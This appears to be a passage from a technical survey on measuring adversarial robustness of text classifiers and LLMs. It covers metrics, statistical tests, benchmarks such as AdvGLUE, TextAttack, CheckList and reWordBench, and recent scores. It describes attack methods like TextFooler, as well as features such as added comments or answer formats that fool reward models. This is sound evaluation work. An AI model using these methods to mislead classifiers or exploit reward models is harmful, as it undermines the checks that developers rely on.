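The attack success rate shows how often somebody who searches for a damaging change will find one. It covers only the set C of datapoints that the model classified correctly at first:

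$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\mathbf{1}[\text{the search finds an } x'_i \text{ with } f(x'_i)\neq y_i]$$

The worst-of-k error shows how many texts the model gets wrong in at least one of k versions, where x′ᵢⱼ is version j of text i:

$$\text{worst-of-}k\text{ error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le k}\mathbf{1}[f(x'_{ij})\neq y_i]$$

With k = 1, this is the ordinary error rate on perturbed text. As k grows, it approaches the true worst-case error. Some studies average over C instead of all N datapoints, as Iyyer and colleagues did when they counted broken reviews.

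### Seventy changes behind a three-point drop

Suppose a tester puts one random typo into each of 1,000 texts, and accuracy falls from 92% to 89%.

| | Right with typo | Wrong with typo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right originally | 870 | 50 | 920 |
| Wrong originally | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

Accuracy fell by 3 points, but 70 texts changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With two possible labels, the flip rate is therefore 7%. With more labels it could be higher, because some of the 60 texts that stayed wrong may have gone from one wrong label to another. The model lost 50 of its 920 right answers, or 5.4%. Accuracy would also have fallen by 3 points if 30 texts had become wrong and none had become right, or if 110 had become wrong and 80 had become right, but the model would be far less stable in the second case.

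To check whether the drop could be due to chance, the tester needs only the 70 texts that changed status. If typos did no harm on average, each of these texts would be as likely to have become right as wrong, like 70 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 20 has a probability of about 0.0004. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, and a quick approximation uses b for the texts that became wrong and c for those that became right:

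$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{50-20}{\sqrt{70}} \approx 3.6$$

A value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% margin of error on the drop is about 1.6 points, so the true drop is probably between 1.4 and 4.6 points. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of texts, the margin would be 2.6 points.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses exams to explain the advantage of paired comparisons. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The difference means more if both students took the same exam. On a programming benchmark with 164 questions, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of two models can detect a difference of about 11 points, and a paired comparison can detect a difference of about 8.

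The paired test only makes sense if the tester chose the perturbations without looking at the model's answers. A search such as TextFooler starts from texts that the model gets right, so answers can only change from right to wrong, and even a few failures would look significant. If each text has several random versions, the tester should first average the results for each text, because versions of the same text are not independent observations.

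### How repeated tries raise the failure rate

Suppose every paraphrase of every text has the same probability p of making the model wrong, independently of the others. The model gets one paraphrase right with probability 1 − p and all k of them right with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The paraphrasing network of Iyyer and colleagues broke 41.8% of film-review sentences with up to ten paraphrases each. Setting the formula equal to 0.418 with k = 10 gives p = 5.3%. By this calculation, a model that gets about one paraphrase in twenty wrong will make at least one error on two-fifths of the sentences when each has ten paraphrases. With 20 paraphrases each, 66% of the sentences would break, and with 50, 93% would.

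In reality the failures are not independent, because some sentences are much more fragile than others and paraphrases of one sentence tend to keep the same misleading words. Suppose half the sentences never fail and the others fail on 16.5% of their paraphrases. Ten paraphrases would again break about 42% of all sentences, but the average failure rate per paraphrase would be 8.3% rather than 5.3%. Doubling the number of paraphrases would raise the share of broken sentences to only 49%, because half of them cannot break.

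In the extreme case, 41.8% of the sentences would fail on every paraphrase and the rest on none. The published percentage is therefore consistent with an average failure rate per paraphrase anywhere from 5.3% to 41.8%. Studies could avoid this problem by reporting the error for several values of k, including k = 1. Two worst-of-k figures are comparable only if they use the same k.

### How the attack success rate depends on the starting point

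Since the attack success rate leaves out texts that the model got wrong at first, it is tied to the original accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{original accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, ran TextFooler on a BERT film-review classifier with 100 texts. BERT classified 48 correctly, and TextFooler misled it on 45 of these. Accuracy fell from 48% to 3%, and the attack success rate was 45/48, or 93.75%. If a classifier started at 92% accuracy and was misled on the same 45 texts, the success rate would be only 49%. The paper also defines the attack success rate a second way, dividing by all the texts instead of the correctly classified ones. By that definition, the result for BERT would be 45%.

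A starting accuracy of 48% is no better than guessing at random between two labels. BERT's accuracy was 86% to 93% in the earlier experiments on film reviews, so this classifier had probably not learned the task, and its failures are weak evidence about classifiers that have.

An attack can have a higher success rate on one dataset than on another and still leave the model more accurate there, if the model started out more accurate. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), one attack succeeded on 31.1% of the texts that BERT had classified correctly in one dataset, lowering its accuracy from 67.5% to 46.5%. In another dataset, the attack succeeded on 38.3% of such texts, and accuracy fell from 83.2% to 51.3%.

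Gidatkar and colleagues also report success rates of 0% against RoBERTa and Flan-T5, and describe both models as remarkably resilient. For RoBERTa, this result is based on only seven texts, because the model had already misclassified the other 13 of 20. An attack that works on 35% of texts would still fail on seven in a row about one time in twenty. The paper's summary gives RoBERTa's original accuracy as 20% instead of 35%, which would leave only four texts to attack.

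A success rate of 0% can also come from a broken model. If a classifier gives the same answer to every text, it gets some texts right by luck, and no perturbation can make it wrong on those. Accuracies as low as 20% or 35% are consistent with this but don't prove it. Jin and colleagues brought almost every model they attacked below 10% accuracy, so a 0% success rate is a reason to check how many texts the search attacked and whether the model's answers vary.

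### A stricter definition of success

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, argue that the usual attack success rate exaggerates what attacks achieve. They fine-tuned 19 models of up to 13 billion parameters to sort news by topic and to judge sentence pairs, and attacked them with five programs. Like Cen and colleagues, they count a wrong answer as a success only if the text is valid, but they also require a separate detector to take the text for a normal one. With vᵢ again marking valid texts, and rᵢ equal to 1 if the detector accepts the text,

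$$\text{strict success rate} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\mathbf{1}[f(x'_i)\neq y_i]\;v_i\;r_i$$

A detector that rejected everything would bring this rate to zero, so Gupta and colleagues also report how often the detector rejects unaltered texts. It rejected 6.6% of the unaltered sentence pairs and 0.8% of the unaltered news texts.

TextFooler's success rate against one model, GPT2-XL, fell from 94.9% to 6% on sentence pairs. This case particularly favours the defence because the team had trained the detector on TextFooler's own output. But the detector also caught many of the other programs' texts. On news, it caught more than 75% of the valid successes of every program except BAE.

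Invalid texts also contributed to the drop. On sentence pairs, the correct label had changed for about 40% of the texts from three of the programs, and for a larger share of BAE's. On news, the share was 11% to 32%. GPT-4 judged these labels, and the team estimates that it was wrong 10% to 20% of the time, so its mistakes alone could account for the lowest of these figures.

The strict rate is useful to somebody who runs a spam filter with a detector in front of it, but the detector condition is a distraction when the goal is to find a classifier's errors. If the classifier sends a customer's mistyped complaint to the wrong department, that is an error even if a detector finds the complaint abnormal. A tester looking for errors should therefore report the rate of valid successes and give the detector's results separately.

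### The flip probability of a single text

All of these measures describe the model as a whole. To find out which texts are fragile, a tester can perturb each one many times at random and estimate its flip probability, q. With m random versions x′₁ to x′ₘ of the text x,

$$q(x) = P[f(x')\neq f(x)] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[f(x'_j)\neq f(x)]$$

A sentence's q is the share of its permitted typos that change the model's answer. If one typo in 200 changes it, q is 0.5%, and if 100 do, q is 50%. A worst-case test counts both sentences as failures. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) draws the same distinction between average-case and worst-case robustness for images, and recommends the average case for debugging.

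If a text's flip probability is q, an estimate from m random versions has a standard error of √(q(1−q)/m). For a flip probability of 10%, that is 6.7 points with 20 versions and 3 points with 100. If none of 100 versions changes the answer, the true probability could still be as high as 3%. Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each image for a stable estimate, so they derived formulas that approximate the result from the model's gradients. Their formulas assume that noise shifts the input by small continuous amounts, which does not describe swapping two letters. But a tester who only wants to separate fragile texts from sturdy ones needs far fewer copies. Testing 100 versions of each of 1,000 texts takes 100,000 runs, which would cost about $0.80 with BERT and $60 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the prices Valdes Gonzalez gives.

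If the model classifies the original text correctly, q is the probability that a perturbation causes an error. If the model gets the original wrong, a change in its predicted label may correct the error, and with only two labels it always does. A list of fragile texts should therefore show whether the model classified each original correctly.

### Finding errors without labels

If a classifier gives different labels to two texts that deserve the same one, at least one label is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct label. Software engineers call checking for this metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports 561,267 such tests of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. Most of the 36 rules required an answer to stay the same after a change such as a typo or paraphrase, and a few required it to change,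 for example when a negation was added. The models broke a rule in 18% of the tests.

Team members read more than 900 of the violations and judged 62% to be real faults. The others were false alarms, most often because the perturbation had changed the text too much or too little. For example, one misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul". *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software used in these tests, reports false-alarm rates of 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task.

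The method also misses errors that stay the same when the text changes. Cho and colleagues had labels for the originals, so they could count these errors. In about 27% of all tests, the model's answer to the original was wrong but the test reported no violation. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the test reported a violation, so the tests flagged only about a quarter of the cases in which the original answer was wrong.

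### Whether flips reveal errors on unperturbed text

Flip probability would be more useful if fragile texts were also the ones that the model misclassifies without any perturbation, but the results of Cho and colleagues offer little evidence of this. By their figures, a keyboard typo changed the answer for about 21% of the originals that the models had got wrong and 20% of those they had got right. Paraphrases separated the two groups better, changing the answer for 23% of the wrong ones and 14% of the right ones. These results come from single perturbations and include tasks where answers are hard to compare, so a careful estimate of each text's flip probability might separate the groups better.

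A signal based on perturbations would also have to do better than the classifier's confidence, which requires no perturbations. Confidence is the probability the classifier gives to its chosen label. Researchers compare the two signals using the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

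Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made this comparison for image classifiers. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as rotating it by two degrees, and counted how often the label stayed the same. On clean images, this count had an AUROC of 0.700, compared with 0.876 for confidence. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, where a second signal would be most useful, the count's AUROC was 0.508, close to guessing.

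A short proof helps to explain the result. A classifier computes a raw score for each label and chooses the highest. Suppose the scores are 3 for "negative" and 1 for "positive", so the margin is 2. A perturbation can flip the answer only if the two scores move towards each other by at least 2 in total. In general, if γ is the margin and Δ is the list of changes in all the scores, a flip requires

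$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

where ‖Δ‖ is the overall size of the change, the square root of the sum of its squares. Answers with small margins therefore flip most easily, and these are mostly the answers with low confidence. Flips can reveal something new only if wrong answers shift more than right ones that have the same margin. Kalita and Singh found almost no such difference on clean images.

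The inequality also applies to text classifiers, but the finding about clean images may not. Even for images, flips helped when something had distorted the confidence. When an attacker had altered images very slightly, a score based partly on flips separated them from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence.

Earlier results on images are mixed. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, proposed detecting errors by checking whether a classifier's answers are unstable when the image is transformed. They show two images classified with equal confidence, where only the misclassified one's scores fluctuated under transformation. But Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022) compared many ways of detecting errors in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, and plain confidence did best overall.

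The main evidence in favour of flips for text comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*. They prompted two language models, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, on ten classification datasets, and measured how often the answer changed when they reworded the instruction or reordered the solved examples in the prompt. Unstable answers were more often wrong, with a correlation of up to about −0.4 between instability and accuracy. They then had the models abstain on the least reliable items. Choosing these items by instability instead of confidence raised the average score by 4.1 points for GPT-J and 5.0 for GPT-Neo when the perturbations were alternative instructions written by people.

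Both models are small and old, and their confidence was unreliable because they favoured certain labels regardless of the text. Chen and colleagues also changed the prompt rather than the text being classified. A tester with a fine-tuned classifier should therefore try the model's confidence first. For a prompted LLM that provides no usable probabilities, flips may be the best signal available. With a few hundred labelled texts, a tester can compute the AUROC of both signals to see which works better for their model.

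### Answers that change without a perturbation

An LLM may give two different answers to the same text, because it normally draws each word at random from a range of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, but even setting it to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs that should have been identical. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), three models classified German survey answers twice at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Only Mistral NeMo repeated all its labels, although GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 came close.

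Repeated runs can differ a lot at higher temperatures. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) measured agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Kappa was 0.78 for GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.53 for GPT-4o at 0.7.

If a classifier's answers vary between runs on the same text, a tester who ignores this variation will blame perturbations for changes that would have happened anyway. The simplest remedy is to run the original texts twice. If 4% of the answers differ between these runs and 7% differ between the original and perturbed texts, only about 3 points of the flip rate are due to the perturbation. The accuracy drop needs no such correction on average, because random changes affect accuracy on the original and perturbed texts equally.

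Subtraction is less reliable for a single text. Suppose the model answers "negative" in 60% of runs on the original and 90% on the perturbed version. Two runs on the original disagree 48% of the time, while a run on the original and a run on the perturbed version disagree 42% of the time. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives −6 points, even though the perturbation changed the model's behaviour.

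Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare the whole range of answers instead. Their test, adapted here to labels, works as follows:

1. Run the model several times on the original and equally often on the perturbed text.
2. Measure how much the two sets of answers differ, for example in the share of "negative".
3. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two equal groups, and measure the difference again. Repeat this many times.
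4. Count how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones. If this is rare, the perturbation probably had an effect.

Suppose the model answers "negative" in 18 of 20 runs on the original text and 12 of 20 on the perturbed text. Splitting those 40 answers at random into two groups of 20 would produce a difference at least that large about 6.5% of the time. That is just above the usual 5% threshold, so 40 runs are not quite enough to establish even a change this large, and testing every text this way would be expensive.

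For a whole test set, averaging a few runs per text is more practical. Wang estimates that averaging and pairing together would lower the smallest detectable difference on the 164 programming questions from about 11 points to between 2 and 4. Averaging cannot remove the uncertainty from having only 164 questions. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) ran each combination of model and prompt three times on 428 software issue reports. It took the majority label as the final answer and compared the runs with Cochran's Q, which extends the paired test to three or more sets of answers.

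Repeated runs on the same text can show whether the model is unsure of its label. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) classified each passage from British police logs five times at a temperature of 0.7, on the reasoning that the label will vary only where the model is nearly undecided.

Cho and colleagues repeated each of their 99,099 failed tests until it had run ten times. Only 28% failed every time, and 38% failed in at most half of the runs, yet the team concludes that randomness is not a major concern. The team did not repeat the tests that had passed, some of which would presumably have failed on another run.

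Randomness distorts searches most, because they run the model so often. Suppose an LLM misclassifies an unaltered text in 2% of runs. A search that tries 100 rewordings that don't change this error rate has an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, and will report the rewording that got it as adversarial. Before recording a success, the tester should run both the original and the reworded text several more times.

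## Choosing a ready-made benchmark

Testers can use a published test instead of building one. Some published tests are fixed collections of altered texts with their labels, which let testers compare a classifier's scores directly with other models' scores. Others are programs that alter any texts the tester supplies. These can test a classifier on the kind of text it will receive in use, but the tester has to check whether the altered texts are valid.

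### Noise: WildNLP and LANTERN

WildNLP is a program library that Rychalska, Basaj and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Models in the Wild*. Its download page, PyPI's *Text aspects for nlp models*, lists eleven kinds of corruption:

- swapping two characters within a word
- removing characters or spaces
- imitating slips on a keyboard
- confusing characters as text-recognition software does
- using common misspellings, or words that sound alike, from Wikipedia's lists
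- removing articles such as "the", or using the wrong ones
- writing numbers as words
- adding or removing punctuation
- adding or removing white space
- inserting a string of characters
- hiding one letter of a positive or negative word behind an asterisk

The library includes processing for four datasets: film reviews, the SNLI sentence pairs, questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD), and news stories in which a model has to find names. Rychalska, Basaj and colleagues found that on these four tasks, high accuracy on clean text did not guarantee robustness, although newer ways of representing words helped. The models date from 2019, so the library is now more useful than the results. Not every corruption suits every task. For example, writing a number as words doesn't change a film review's label, but it may change the exact answer that a SQuAD scoring script checks for.

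Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, tested similar corruptions on BERT, RoBERTa and two other models. In sorting questions by type, BERT's score fell from 90.4% to 77.4% with one inserted letter and to 58.4% with misspellings from Wikipedia's list. The Wikipedia misspellings, which are hybrid rather than synthetic noise, also caused the large losses for RoBERTa that Sperduti and Moreo attribute to synthetic misspellings.

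Twenty people then judged samples of the altered texts. They found that 94% of the texts with letter errors, repeated words or wrong verb forms kept their meaning. Only 39% of the texts with deleted words, synonyms, added or removed negations, or a new word order were still meaningful and consistent with the label. A tester can therefore apply light letter noise and check only a sample, but should read every text in which a program has deleted, replaced or reordered words.

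Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, published a newer noise test in September 2026. They altered the questions in four multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. A program put a wrong letter in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words, doubled a letter, or removed one. The test covered twelve freely downloadable models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Averaging their published MMLU scores gives these losses, in percentage points:

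| Change | 10% of words | 30% of words | 50% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong letter | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| letter removed | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| letter doubled | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

With a wrong letter in half the words, Phi-3.5-mini lost 10.6 points, while Gemma 7B lost only 3.4. Kodavali and Singh generated the data with three random seeds, and MMLU scores typically varied by a point or less across them.

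The paper found no clear pattern on GPQA and suggests that the questions' difficulty outweighs the effect of typos. A simpler explanation is that the models had little accuracy to lose. Seven of the twelve scored below 30% on the questions without typos, and guessing among four options gives 25%.

Tables of robustness results can mislead if read too quickly. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma-2-2B scored 7.4% on clean questions and 22.2% when 10% of the words had typos. Kodavali and Singh count it among the most robust models, but the questions have up to ten options, so the clean score is below what guessing would give. A fault in the clean run, such as a script that failed to find the answers, seems more likely than typos tripling the model's ability.

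Kodavali and Singh checked the altered questions by comparing word frequencies and numerical summaries of meaning before and after the changes. Neither comparison shows that a person could still read a particular question. LANTERN is useful for comparing small LLMs, but someone testing a classifier would learn more by adding noise to their own texts, using MulTypo if the typos should resemble those people make when typing.

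### AdvGLUE and its filters

GLUE is a widely used collection of language tasks, and AdvGLUE is an adversarial version of five of them: film-review sentiment, recognizing duplicate questions, and three tasks about how two texts are related. Wang, Xu and colleagues built it using 14 methods (*Adversarial GLUE*, 2021). These include TextBugger, which misspells the words that matter most to the model, as well as TextFooler and the paraphrasing network of Iyyer and colleagues. The test set has 4,978 items.

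The altered texts had to pass through several filters:

1. A search program attacks one of three models: BERT, RoBERTa, or a group of RoBERTa models working together.
2. The text stays in only if it also misleads the other two models.
3. A program discards texts in which more than 15% of the words have changed. For changes to whole sentences, it keeps those most similar to the original.
4. Five crowd workers label the text. At least four must agree, and their label must be the original one. The workers first had to label at least 85% of a set of practice items correctly.

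These steps filtered out about 90% of the successful attacks. On film reviews, filtering cut TextFooler's success rate from 95.4% to 9.0%. For duplicate questions, the filters removed 96% of the successful attacks on average.

Most of the discarded 90% of texts were never read by an annotator. According to the paper's breakdown, 60% to 80% of all texts were dropped before that stage because they did not mislead the other models or changed too many words. Of the texts that remained, 30% to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed, and another 20% to 30% because they chose a different label, so the annotators accepted between 30% and 50% of what they read. The paper's summary describes the discarded 90% as texts that changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but the figure reflects how strict the whole procedure was and is much too high as an estimate of how many adversarial texts are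 invalid.

The workers also didn't check two groups of texts, which Wang and colleagues treated as valid from the start: distractions, such as a meaningless phrase at the end of a sentence, and human-written examples from earlier collections. Together these make up 1,760 items, or 35% of the test set.

### Running a fresh attack

TextAttack, a library from 2020, contains many of the published search programs, including TextFooler and TextBugger. It looks for weaknesses in whichever model the tester connects, whereas AdvGLUE contains texts that misled BERT and RoBERTa. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, point out that TextAttack offers only methods developed before 2021. A tester who wants an LLM to rewrite the texts would have to add that method separately.

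Wang and Lin used TextAttack to compare defences, which are ways of training a classifier to resist attacks. They trained BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and the newer BGE-M3 with eight defences. The six datasets cover film reviews, sentence pairs and common-sense questions. They ran the attacks on whole test sets, whereas earlier studies had often used a small sample.

TextFooler lowered undefended BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 91.5% to 6.6%, and undefended DeBERTa's from 95.2% to 8.6%. The most successful defence was Wang and Lin's own, TTSO++. It raised accuracy under attack to 43.3% for BERT and 56.1% for DeBERTa, hardly changed their accuracy on clean reviews, and added about 10% to the training time.

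TTSO++ divides the classifier's raw scores by a number called the temperature during training, which makes the predicted probabilities more even. The temperature is

$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p)$$

where H(p) measures how uncertain the prediction is. Wang and Lin credit the improvement to better-judged confidence. However, TextFooler relies on the classifier's scores to decide which words to replace, so a defence can also succeed by making those scores less informative, while texts that would mislead the classifier still exist. One way to find out would be to attack the defended classifier with a search that uses only its labels.

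The benchmark also counts every wrong answer as a successful attack, even when the altered text no longer fits its original label. It suits a developer who wants to compare defences for a fine-tuned classifier. Wang and Lin left out LLMs because Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 did worse than the smaller models on clean text, but this reason is weaker for newer LLMs.

### CheckList

CheckList, the method Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues presented in *Beyond Accuracy*, has the tester write separate tests for each ability a task requires, such as understanding negation or coping with typos. Gupta and colleagues describe three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known labels, like the sentence about the plane that wasn't awful. A directional test makes a change that should alter the classifier's answer, and an invariance test makes a change that shouldn't.

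The following invariance test comes from AdvGLUE, which borrowed the method. The task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Part of the test | Content |
|---|---|
| Ability | ignoring irrelevant text |
| Question | What was the population of the Dutch Republic before this emigration? |
| Sentence | "… the entire population of the Dutch Republic amounted to ca." |
| Correct answer | no, because the sentence breaks off before the number |
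| Change | add a randomly generated web link after the question |
| Expected result | the answer is still "no" |
| Actual result | all three models used to build AdvGLUE switched to "yes" |

A tester would apply the same change to many questions and report how often the answer changed. Invariance and directional tests can also use unlabelled messages from a classifier's users, whereas a minimum functionality test needs labels.

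Gupta and colleagues ran 53 CheckList tests on 19 models that they had fine-tuned to recognize duplicate questions. All the models scored above 89% on the standard test set, but accuracy on the CheckList tests was as low as 51%. On seven of the tests, no model exceeded 60%. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off.

The main drawback is the labour involved. Moradi and Samwald note that many of the tests require people to write examples from scratch, which takes time and creativity. But a failed test points to a problem with a particular ability, whereas a successful TextFooler attack may only show that one odd synonym changed the answer.

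### Changing the instruction or the question

PromptRobust, a benchmark from 2023, alters the instruction to an LLM and leaves the datapoint unchanged. For example, it might misspell a word in the request to classify the review "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as positive or negative, but it wouldn't edit the review. According to *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark changes characters, words, sentences and meaning, and changes to words do the most harm.

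Such a test is useful for choosing a prompt, or for a service whose users write their own instructions. It is less useful for finding error-prone texts, since a bad instruction can affect how every text is classified. The fix also differs, since a developer can correct a typo in an instruction once but can't stop users from sending mistyped reviews.

In February 2026, Kostić and colleagues published results for 23 LLMs on MMLU, AMEGA (a set of medical cases that require written answers) and 1,000 questions from SQuAD. They used Llama 3.3 70B to write two altered versions of each benchmark's questions. In one, Llama replaced words with synonyms. In the other, a parser found sentences that allowed a grammatical change, such as turning active into passive, and Llama made the change.

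Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by an average of 7.7 points, and grammatical changes lowered it by 1.6. The losses were 3.4 and 2.7 points on SQuAD, on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, and 1.25 and 0.54 points out of 50 on AMEGA.

Some of the synonyms probably made the questions harder or unfair. In one question about Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory. The altered version offers "Ladder of necessities" instead, although the LLM was instructed to keep technical terms. Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the rewrites, so it is unclear how much of the 7.7-point loss comes from mistakes like this.

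Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, but they aren't necessarily more fragile. Llama 3.2 1B may have lost only 0.9 points because it started at 25.7%, about the level of guessing. On the other two benchmarks, larger models tended to lose less.

The models' ranking on MMLU hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.98 with synonyms and 0.99 with grammatical changes. On SQuAD and AMEGA it was between 0.87 and 0.93. A tester who only wants to know which model is best may therefore get nearly the same answer from the original MMLU, even though its scores overstate how well models handle reworded questions.

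### Reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with some irrelevant feature, the chatbot can learn to use that feature to score well. Choosing the better of two answers is a classification task with two labels, so the same kinds of test apply to reward models.

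Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered the items of RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. They used 28 changes of three kinds:

- Fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the answers, or adding a random web link.
- Imitations of natural noise, including typos, paraphrases by Llama 3 70B, speech-recognition errors, and foreign letters that look like English ones.
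- Changes for particular subjects, such as renaming the variables in a computer program, or adding the comment "bad" to every line of the better program and "good" to every line of the worse one.

Most of the changes affect both answers in the same way. Quotation marks, for example, might justify a lower style score, but they shouldn't change which answer is better. The benchmark therefore measures how often the model still prefers the better answer. Wu and colleagues checked a small number of texts by hand and acknowledge that the simulated natural noise doesn't always preserve the meaning.

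All ten leading reward models that Wu and colleagues tested lost accuracy, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. The mathematics problems allowed a shortcut, because every correct solution in the original benchmark puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

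They then tried to repair a reward model by training it on paraphrases. Let R(x, y) be the model's score for answer y to prompt x, s the score it should give, and ỹ a paraphrase of the answer. Training minimizes the average of

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2 + 10\,\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The first term penalizes wrong scores, and the second penalizes giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores. The table gives accuracy before and after the changes in reWordBench, and the drop in accuracy from paraphrases alone.

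| Part of the benchmark | Standard model | Repaired model | Loss from paraphrases, standard and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% | 5.0, 1.4 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% | 6.6, 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% | 11.8, 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% | 4.9, 5.5 |

Accuracy on altered text rose by three to four points everywhere except on safety, where the repaired model did worse on both original and altered text. Accuracy on original text fell by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Wu and colleagues stress that training on paraphrases also helped with other changes. On difficult chat and reasoning, it helped only with those other changes, and paraphrases lowered accuracy about as much as before or slightly more.

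The repair also seemed to improve a chatbot. When the repaired reward model selected the chatbot's answers, an LLM judge rated them above the standard model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons.

### The benchmarks compared

| Test | Contents | Check on validity | Models used to select the texts | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildNLP | program with 11 corruptions | left to the tester | none | adding noise to one's own texts |
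| LANTERN | exam questions with letter errors at three rates | statistics only | none | comparing small LLMs |
| AdvGLUE | 4,978 items in five tasks | five readers each for about two-thirds of the items | BERT and RoBERTa | comparing fine-tuned classifiers |
| Wang and Lin | two attacks on six datasets | filters built into the attacks | each model under test | comparing defences |
| TextAttack | search programs from before 2021 | built-in filters, then the tester | the tester's own model | finding one model's weak spots |
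| CheckList | tests grouped by ability | people design the tests | none | diagnosing what a model cannot do |
| PromptRobust | altered instructions | the datapoints stay the same | LLMs of about 2023 | choosing a prompt |
| Kostić and colleagues | reworded questions from three benchmarks | no human check | none | question answering by LLMs |
| reWordBench | 28 changes to prompts and answers | small manual checks | none | reward models |

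### Recent scores

The most recent tests mostly measure question answering, so their scores are only a rough guide to classification performance. The table shows MMLU accuracy from the two 2026 studies described above.

| Date | Change to MMLU | Model | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | wrong letter in 50% of words | Phi-4 | 76.9% | 70.1% |
| September 2026 | wrong letter in 50% of words | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 68.0% | 60.9% |
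| February 2026 | synonyms | GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 76.4% |
| February 2026 | synonyms | Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 76.1% |
| February 2026 | synonyms | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9% | 76.1% |
| February 2026 | synonyms | GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 70.7% |

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), from May, gives losses from random changes to prompts of 6.9% for GPT-5-nano and 22.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*aiXamine* (August 2026) ranks LLMs by the average of ten scores for adversarial robustness. GPT-5 scored 71.6, GPT-4o 62.6, Claude 3.5 62.7 and Claude 4.5 61.6, so the newer Claude model was no better on this measure. The average can combine very different results, as GPT-5's ten scores range from 47.1 to 90.1. The scores also cover only difficult texts, so they don't show how much the alterations lowered accuracy.

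### How a fixed benchmark ages

A fixed adversarial benchmark becomes less informative partly because its texts were chosen for being difficult for older models. BERT averaged 85.8 on GLUE and 33.7 on AdvGLUE, while DeBERTa averaged 92.7 and 60.9. DeBERTa may well be more robust, but the comparison favours it because the filters kept only attacks that had caused errors in BERT and RoBERTa. The BERT model used to select the texts would have misclassified every text that passed the filters, but the BERT scores here come from a different training run.

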